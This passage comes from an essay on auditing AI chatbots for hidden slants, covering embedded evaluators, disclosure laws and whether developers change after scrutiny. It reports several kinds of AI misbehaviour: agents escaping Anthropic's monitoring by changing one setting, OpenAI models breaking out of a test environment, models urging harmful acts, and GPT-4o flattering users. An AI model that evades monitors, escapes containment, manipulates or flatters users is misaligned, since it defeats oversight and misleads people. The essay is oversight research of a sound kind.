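A fair objection is that most harmful influence doesn't work like this. A shop can instruct a model to push certain books, and a company that rewards well-rated answers can end up with a model that flatters users, without hiding anything. The AuditBench results partly support this objection. The agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion just by chatting, because these behaviours appear in ordinary answers. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in its models as low, but it is judging itself and warns that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

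An auditor with a small budget should therefore start with paired prompts and system prompts, which can find the common problems cheaply. A search for concealed aims makes more sense where a few conversations could do a lot of damage. The hotel chatbot might mislead only one user in 100,000, but each of those users could be signing a contract worth millions. Models that advise ministers or military planners are even stronger candidates, though it isn't clear who would audit a government's own models.

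Better routine audits could also make concealment more attractive. A company that expects outsiders to compare its AI's answers about rival brands gains less from an obvious slant. If it is still determined to favour someone, it has more reason to do so only where auditors are unlikely to look.

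## Inspecting what only the developer can show

Some questions that outside tests can barely touch would take an afternoon to answer with the right files. An auditor who wants to know whether ChatGPT favours advertisers, and whether anyone meant it to, would ask OpenAI for six kinds of record:

- Training data, which the auditor could search for advertisers' names and for text that a sponsor supplied.
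- Reward criteria, including the guidelines for people who rate answers. These would show what kind of answer the company encouraged.
- Every deployed instruction, including the versions for particular countries, business customers and test groups.
- Split-test results. If one version of the chatbot sold more meal kits but left users less satisfied, and the company released it anyway, the auditor would know what it had been willing to trade.
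- Usage logs, from which the auditor could draw real conversations at random and count how many people a slant had reached.
- Internal test failures, which would show what problems the company had found and whether it had fixed them.

Because the developer holds all of these records, the auditor also has to find out whether the set is complete. Comparing the records helps. For example, if a logged conversation begins with an instruction that isn't on the company's list, the list is incomplete.

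Talking to staff helps even more. If a company has 2,000 memos about product changes and one records a decision to favour advertisers, an auditor who reads 100 at random has a 5% chance of seeing it. An employee who was at the meeting where the decision was made could point to the memo at once. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a design from the policy research organisation GovAI, recommends giving evaluators access to systems, staff and documents together, so that they can check each against the others.

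### Meta's leaked guidelines

The Meta rules that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, which Reuters revealed in August 2025, were a record of this kind. The leaked document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long and defined acceptable answers for the staff and contractors who trained Meta's chatbots. It also allowed a chatbot to tell someone with advanced colon cancer that the usual treatment is to poke the stomach with healing crystals, because Meta had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

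Testing had already exposed some of the behaviour towards children. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with users who said they were under age. Meta dismissed the newspaper's tests as manufactured and hypothetical. It couldn't dismiss its own rulebook on those grounds, which, according to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and called the passages about children erroneous.

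The guidelines did not permit everything the newspaper had found. For example, they prohibited describing sexual acts to a child during role play. An investigator would have needed both the test conversations and the document to distinguish what Meta had approved from what its chatbots did in breach of the rules. They would also have needed the logs to find out how often the chatbots gave such answers.

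### Published specifications and system cards

Some developers voluntarily publish behaviour specifications, which describe how their models should act. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. The Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis. This gives outsiders a standard to test against. If paired prompts reveal a consistent slant towards one party, OpenAI can't reply that its rules allow it.

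Outsiders can't check whether the people who rate answers in training follow the published rules or private ones. Meta said the leaked passages were inconsistent with its policies. So the staff training its chatbots were apparently using guidance that broke the company's rules, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the policies.

A specification also may not cover all of a developer's models. Anthropic wrote its constitution for the Claude models it offers to the general public, and has said that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Testing the public Claude therefore reveals little about a version built for one customer.

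System cards report how a developer tested a model. Outsiders can repeat any test whose questions and scoring are public, as Amayuelas and colleagues did with Anthropic's test of even-handedness. For everything else, they have to trust the developer's choice of which tests to run and what to report, and some passages are too vague to check. The 2025 card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini says the training data included "information that we partner with third parties to access". A reader can't tell whether any of those partners were advertisers or governments. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, gave OpenAI zero for its disclosure of how it acquired data.

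Developers sometimes let outsiders review an unpublished report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is one such review, written for METR, a non-profit evaluator. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review, though it removed nothing. Such reviewers can spot a weak argument, but they are unlikely to discover a fact that the company left out.

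### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded assessors are independent evaluators who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Other industries have used similar arrangements for decades. Charnock and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant, and that a federal bank regulator keeps staff permanently at the largest banks.

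In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could escape it by changing a single setting. Anthropic fixed another gap within 24 hours of hearing about it. According to METR, some of the flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

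A larger arrangement followed in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave up the veto, but it can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

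Redaction can leave readers with little to check. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions on risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, even though METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

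Evidence of harmful influence should need less redaction. Publishing an instruction to favour one brand of running shoe would do little to help a competitor build a better model. The contract behind the instruction might be confidential, but an assessor could report that there was a contract without publishing the price.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal activity. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

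The table compares these arrangements with METR's at Anthropic. It draws on Transluce's announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and from how it develops them | Offices and internal tools, much like an employee | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
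| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of training by reward | Saved versions of the model, samples from training and tests, and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
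| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that show up in a model's internal activity during training | The model's internals | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

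Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an employee might mention that managers had rewarded answers that kept people chatting. Without a document to prove it, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

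According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a political slant discovered three weeks before an election, because with a month's delay voters wouldn't learn of it until after they had voted. An agreement that covered political influence would need a much shorter delay or an exception for elections.

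Critics say OpenAI's assessors have too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

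OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are good and is glad that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but he says the programme doesn't keep Altman's promise.

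In December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite verdict, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's right to describe such limits publicly matters because, without it, people might later read an inconclusive report as reassuring.

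### Influence on the public is mostly out of scope

None of these arrangements is designed to find out whether a chatbot favours advertisers, a political party or its owner. Transluce's comes closest, because Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's alignment tests work, and those tests cover manipulation by models, among other things. The assessment could reveal that the tests miss subtle pressure on users, but it wouldn't show what OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to recommend or rewarded it for recommending.

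Apollo's assignment has a more basic limit. OpenAI describes it as a check on whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model deliberately trained to favour its developer's products would be carrying out those intentions, so it could pass such an assessment.

The narrow focus is an understandable response to an incident in summer 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The same is true of much harmful influence. A reward that favours flattery, for instance, is easier to recognise in the training records than in the finished model's answers.

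Charnock and colleagues also focus on how companies use AI internally, but part of their design would suit an audit of influence. They warn that models may influence users in systematic ways that are hard to detect from individual conversations, and suggest having AI models grade many real conversations while people read a smaller sample. An assessor who did this with ChatGPT's logs could draw the 30,000 random conversations needed to catch steering that occurs once in 10,000.

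The assessor would have to protect users' privacy, which may be the biggest obstacle. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories call for evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to customers' sensitive data. Private chats would often fall under that exception. The compromise might be to let assessors write the questions, run them over the logs on the company's computers, and read only conversations from users who had agreed.

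Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly to the rush towards auditing. Cotra argues that methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control are too immature for an auditor to verify much cleanly, and that companies should publish the underlying evidence so that others can develop standards. This objection applies only partly to influence. How to decide whether a shift in opinion is harmful is just as unsettled, but an assessor could start by checking whether a system prompt mentions a sponsor, which requires no new science.

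### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring an inspection for harmful influence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers harmful manipulation and, as Charnock and colleagues note, calls for qualified independent evaluators to test models. The code mainly concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, and probably wasn't intended for a chatbot that favours one meal-kit company. Developers send their full reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries only where needed to deal with the risk, so the public may never see the results. The AI Act separately makes companies tell people when they are talking to an AI, but this doesn't reveal what the AI has been told to say.

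The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a stronger right, though it wasn't written for chatbots. Approved researchers can ask for unpublished data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, which include effects on elections. Requests go through a national regulator, and the company can ask for changes if the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The detailed rules, adopted in 2025, give split-test results as an example of data researchers might request. The right applies only to services that the Commission has designated. A researcher could try to use it for Grok's activity on X, which is a designated platform, but not for a standalone chatbot that hasn't been designated.

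California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A slant in a model's answers that shifted a million votes would fall outside this definition, since it would injure nobody and damage no property. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year, as Charnock and colleagues report. That law also centres on catastrophic risks.

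A July 2025 US executive order addresses political slant by requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users asked for them or can readily see them. Developers can show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, all of which an auditor would want. But the disclosure goes to the agency buying the model, which doesn't have to publish it, and the order doesn't require an independent check.

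The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, in which companies voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as a way of keeping that pledge, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. None of the four is designed to test for a slant towards advertisers or a political party, so a company can apparently meet the pledge without letting anyone examine its influence on the public.

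| Rule | Could it make a developer show outsiders evidence of influence on the public? |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, for large-scale manipulation, though mainly to the AI Office and hired evaluators |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, to approved researchers, but only for designated services |
| California's SB 53 | No, except where influence contributes to a catastrophe |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Probably not, since its audits centre on catastrophic risks |
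| Federal purchasing order | Yes, for ideological slant, but only to the agency buying the model |
| White House Accord | Only if a company and its auditor agree to include it |

### Who chooses and pays the inspector

All the current assessors depend on the companies they assess, though in different ways. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts access to the companies' models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce isn't accepting payment either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part. Screening for security risks is reasonable, but the company could also use it to exclude a critic.

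Anthropic has a second, different arrangement with Accenture, a consultancy. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture already had a business interest in Claude, because the two companies formed a joint group in 2025 to help large firms adopt it. The AI Evaluator Forum says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems not to meet that standard, however honest its staff are. If it found that Claude steered business customers badly, it would be criticising a product it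 helps to sell.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still have other ties to developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

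Charnock and colleagues argue that excluding everyone with ties to the industry would be impractical because few people have the expertise for this work. They would instead have assessors declare their conflicts, rotate between assignments and wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. There is also some evidence that METR doesn't simply please its host. NPR reported that METR's November findings about Anthropic's use of AI in research had prompted concern in the field and calls for regulation. But this doesn't answer the objection about authority, because Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time with no penalty except bad publicity.

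A common fund, financed by all the large developers and run independently of them, would make assessors less financially dependent on the developer they assess. Each developer would have to contribute whether or not it liked the last report. The fund's managers, instead of the developer, could also choose the assessor and the questions. Assessors would still need the developer's permission to get access, so a legal right of access matters more than the source of the money.

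### When the government is the suspect

Government funding solves the problem of companies paying their own inspectors, but creates another if the government benefits from bias in the AI system. Suppose a ministry quietly asks a developer to make its chatbot more favourable to the ruling party, and the same ministry commissions the safety inspections. Even scrupulous inspectors may never look for this bias, because checking for it isn't in their contract. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors take the most serious unresolved findings to a government body, but here that body would belong to the same government that asked for the bias.

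The American purchasing order shows how a government can shape the test without any secret request. Its example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it includes no example from the political right. An agency could follow the order faithfully and still check models much more closely for left-wing slant than for right-wing slant. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, so models that advise military planners may get less scrutiny than models that help with office work.

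This kind of loyalty is in one respect easier to look for than the hotel chatbot's, because the likely beneficiary is obvious, and Lamerton and Roger's auditors had needed that clue. An inspector could ask about loyalty to the commissioning government in every assessment, search the training data and instructions for signs of it, and report having done so. If every assessment included the question, its removal would be a warning sign.

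Someone independent of that government should also ask it. This is feasible for a public chatbot. A university in another country can run paired prompts about the ruling party and its opponents, and the EU's AI Office can request information about American models sold in Europe. Funding inspectors from several sources and hiring more than one organisation would make it harder for any one government to control what they examine.

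Outsiders, including foreign universities, can't query a model that a government uses only on its own networks, and the developer may be bound to secrecy. The remaining checks are those that democracies already use for secret programmes, such as legislative committees, courts and internal inspectors. These bodies would need staff who know how to search a model for a hidden aim. Employees who report a problem have limited protection. California's whistleblower rules cover catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53, so someone who reported a slant towards the government would probably need to rely on other laws.

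## Do developers change after outside scrutiny?

Suppose auditors publish evidence that a chatbot favours its maker's products, and six months later the slant is gone. The developer may have fixed it because of the audit, but it may also have found the problem itself, or replaced the model for other reasons and removed the slant unintentionally. To credit the audit with confidence, researchers would have to run the same test before and after publication, on chatbots from both the named developer and developers the auditors hadn't named. They would also have to test all of them again later to see whether the fix survived the next release.

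If *A* is the share of slanted answers at the named developers and *B* the share at the others, the estimated effect of the audit is

(*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before)

Suppose the share falls from 30% to 10% at the named developers and from 30% to 22% at the others. The others improved by 8 points without being named, so the audit is credited with 12 points of the named developers' 20-point fall.

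This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the audit, which is doubtful when auditors publicise the worst results they find. If a developer's results vary from one release to the next, an unusually bad release will usually be followed by a better one, even without an audit.

### The Gender Shades re-audit

The best-known attempt to measure what an audit achieved concerns software that analyses faces. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, made by IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (the maker of Face++), that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Their study, Gender Shades, used portraits of members of parliament, with similar numbers of darker- and lighter-skinned people. The programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent their results privately to the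 companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly the following February.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

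The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups that each program served worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first study | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

This comparison falls short of proof mainly because two figures are missing. Amazon and Kairos may have improved as much as the others from a worse start, or not at all. The researchers also didn't choose them at random. They picked Amazon after learning that police used its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades, which makes it a poor example of a company unaffected by the audit.

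Still, the audit probably led the companies to make the fixes sooner. IBM released its new version after 66 days, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The programs improved most on darker-skinned women, the group the study had highlighted, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they already made so few mistakes on lighter-skinned men that there was little to improve.

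The re-audit took place only once, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted. In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily stop selling the technology to police. Campaigners and politicians had cited Gender Shades in letters calling for such restrictions. The audit may have contributed to these decisions, but nobody can separate its influence from that of the protests.

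### Tests of harmful persuasion

The AI safety group FAR.AI has repeatedly run a test that is much closer to harmful influence by chatbots. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which measures whether a model will try to talk someone into something harmful. It counts attempts rather than successes because researchers can't ethically find out whether real people would be persuaded to join a terrorist group.

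It covers 600 statements in six categories. Some are harmless opinions, such as that cake is better than pie. Others are conspiracy theories, or calls to commit violence, torture or child sexual abuse. For each statement, the test has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct the model to persuade a user that the statement is right.
2. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts with a belief of between 0 and 20 on a scale where 100 means certainty.
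3. The model and the simulated user talk for three rounds.
4. GPT-4o, now acting as a judge, decides whether each of the model's messages attempted to persuade. Another model checks for refusals.

The judge agreed with human raters 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on the most harmful topics. When GPT-4o was tested, its measured rate on those topics ranged from 56% to 74%, depending on which models played the user and the judge. A change of a few points between two versions of a model is therefore weak evidence that its behaviour changed, but a change of 50 points is good evidence.

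The original results showed a gap in the models' safeguards. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the most harmful acts, but it tried to persuade the simulated user to commit them in 59 of 100 cases.

FAR.AI also tested three successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version Google released on 6 May 2025 attempted persuasion on extreme topics at a very high rate, and the researchers told Google. In the version released on 17 June, the rate was about 50 percentage points lower for physical violence and for child sexual abuse. Kowal, Timm and colleagues wrote in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) that Google "quickly started work to solve this for future models". FAR.AI also told OpenAI and Anthropic. In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), it reported large improvements in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and credited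 its disclosures with fixes at Google and OpenAI. The same newsletter asked readers for donations, so FAR.AI had an interest in showing results.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from tests of newer models in February 2026. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it about 90% of the time, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and complied with almost any request.

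All three developers had received the earlier findings, so the study has no comparison group that FAR.AI hadn't informed. But the contrast between the three shows that telling a developer about a fault isn't enough to keep it fixed. It also casts doubt on the 2025 success. Gemini's rate had swung widely between releases with no overall trend, so the fall after the disclosure may have been another swing. Google also had at most six weeks between learning of the May results and releasing the June version. That might be enough time for a quick patch, but if Google made one, it didn't carry it over to the next generation.

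In the original tests, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet already refused nearly all requests about trafficking, violence and torture, so their successors might have done just as well if FAR.AI had told nobody about the results. The improvement was also narrow. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to argue for weakening human control of AI, and everyday manipulation is more likely to involve conspiracy theories than torture.

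Gemini 3 Pro's rate also depended on how long it reasoned before answering. It was about 90% at the low reasoning setting and about 25% at the high one, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both. An auditor who used the low setting before a disclosure and the high one afterwards would report a large improvement even if the model hadn't changed.

Google's own publications don't settle whether it has since fixed the problem. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says that its safety results come from improved tests and aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) published research on manipulation that left out dangerous topics such as terrorism and child safety, which it said it tests separately. Developers have good reasons to improve their tests, but each improvement keeps outsiders from comparing new results with old ones.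 Developers could avoid this by running the old test alongside the new one for at least one release.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Scrutiny may also change how much developers disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses its system prompt, the main sources of its licensed training data and its largest government contracts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025.

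The rise in scores in 2024 is good evidence that companies disclose more when asked. The researchers used only published information in the first year, but in the second they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. These companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of the rise. All eight companies scored in both years improved, by an average of 19 points, though AI21 Labs gained 50 and OpenAI only one.

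Several companies explained how they enforce their usage policies, or clarified that they hadn't used human labour to create training data. Some revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. But most remained secretive about the training data itself.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them stricter. A company could have disclosed as much as before and still lost points. The list of companies changed too. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney appeared for the first time, with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

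Some of the decline was real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not, and new indicators can't explain that change. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Among companies with scores in both years, Mistral dropped by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while IBM reached 95, the highest score in the index's history.

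A ranking may motivate companies to avoid a low score more than to earn a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. Avoiding embarrassment doesn't motivate every company, since xAI, which publishes Grok's system prompts, tied for last place.

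The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps these customers ask hard questions before they sign a contract, and the companies can then easily publish the answers. If so, the high scores may reflect pressure from customers more than pressure from the index. People who use a free chatbot don't have the bargaining power of a business customer. The latest edition of the index dates from December 2025, so it doesn't cover commitments companies have made in 2026.

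### The withdrawal of a flattering update

Developers sometimes respond to users' reports even when no auditors are involved. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to praise users and endorse their ideas to an absurd degree. People posted examples online, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the model did well in the company's standard tests and in a split test with a small number of users, so OpenAI went ahead with the release. It promised to test for sycophancy as part of its release process.

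Cause and effect are clearer here than in the other cases, because OpenAI acted within days and said it was responding to the problem users had seen. It could act that fast because it only had to switch back to the previous version. However, this removed only the flattery that the newer version had added, so any that the earlier GPT-4o had shown would have returned.

Users could also recognise the problem from a single conversation, which they can't do with a slight slant towards one brand. But people who enjoy being flattered may not complain at all, and users in the split test had seemed to like the new version.

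### New York City's law on hiring software

If voluntary change is unreliable, a law might force companies to disclose. New York City has tried this with hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates have had to get a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants.

Few developers have changed after outside scrutiny. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

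The other 95% may not have broken the law. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its use qualifies. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gave its scores more weight would need an audit. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, using the software in a way the law doesn't cover, or not using any. Outsiders can't tell which, so the researchers call this "null compliance".

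Employers also had good financial reasons not to publish an audit. The maximum fine comes to $547,500 a year, while an audit that revealed discrimination could lead to a far more expensive lawsuit. The city relied on complaints to find offenders, and applicants were unlikely to complain about software they didn't know existed. With so little chance of detection, an employer applying the deterrence condition would often have decided not to publish.

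The audits that did appear are hard to rely on. Their main measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Nearly all the ratios the student investigators found were above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results kept them private.

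For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. They showed that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 once applicants with missing data were taken into account. In the example above, if another 20 women had applied without stating their sex and none had advanced, the true ratio would be (40 ÷ 120) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.67. Employers and auditors also often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who wanted to know whether a tool had improved would have needed to save a copy of the old audit in time.

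Weak enforcement made matters worse. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement and concluded in December 2025 that it was "ineffective". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, where the city had found one. According to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, which is when a disclosure law most needs enforcing.

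The law changed some behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the rules. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the tools, because human recruiters can also discriminate and no law makes employers publish audits of them.

A disclosure law for chatbots could easily repeat the mistake of letting businesses decide what they must disclose. If it required them to publish any instruction "mainly intended to persuade", a bookshop could describe "recommend sponsored titles first" as help with choosing a book and publish nothing. Requiring every business to publish its full system prompt, or file it with a regulator, would leave much less room for this.

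### Why some findings lead to change

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also reviewed audits by journalists, regulators and others. They concluded that only some audits lead to accountability, and that consequences such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule are fairly uncommon. Gender Shades is famous partly because companies responded to it, so it makes the typical audit seem more effective than it is.

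The cost of the fix probably explains much of the difference. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii ended up with more accurate products, with overall error rates 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points lower. OpenAI had an older version ready to restore. A developer loses almost no business by refusing to write propaganda for terrorists, but it would lose income if it stopped steering users towards advertisers. None of these cases shows a company giving up a profitable slant because outsiders had found it, so they offer little guidance on how a developer would respond.

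Naming several rivals at once may help, because each company can see that its competitors face the same pressure. Gender Shades did this, and so does the transparency index. New York City requires employers to post their audits on their own websites but keeps no central list, which makes it hard for journalists or applicants to compare the audits.

The private warning before Gender Shades went public follows a practice from computer security, where researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before announcing it. This gives the company a reason to act quickly, because it can then announce a fix when the flaw becomes public. IBM had improved results ready when the study came out. FAR.AI also told developers before publishing. If the findings had stayed private, outsiders could not have checked whether anyone had responded.

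Outsiders can have more influence before a release, when a developer can still fix a fault without admitting to customers that it sold them a faulty product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that British and American government institutes found safety problems in tests, and that developers addressed them before release. FAR.AI found a way past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI dealt with it before launch. These findings concern dangerous misuse, which developers and governments already take seriously. They do not show whether a developer would delay a launch because its model slightly favoured the developer's own products.

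Repeated testing takes little effort for what it reveals. FAR.AI's persuasion test takes about ten minutes to run on a model accessed through a developer's API. If FAR.AI had stopped testing in August 2025, Google would appear highly responsive to outside scrutiny. An independent group could run the same test with the same settings on every major release and publish all the results.

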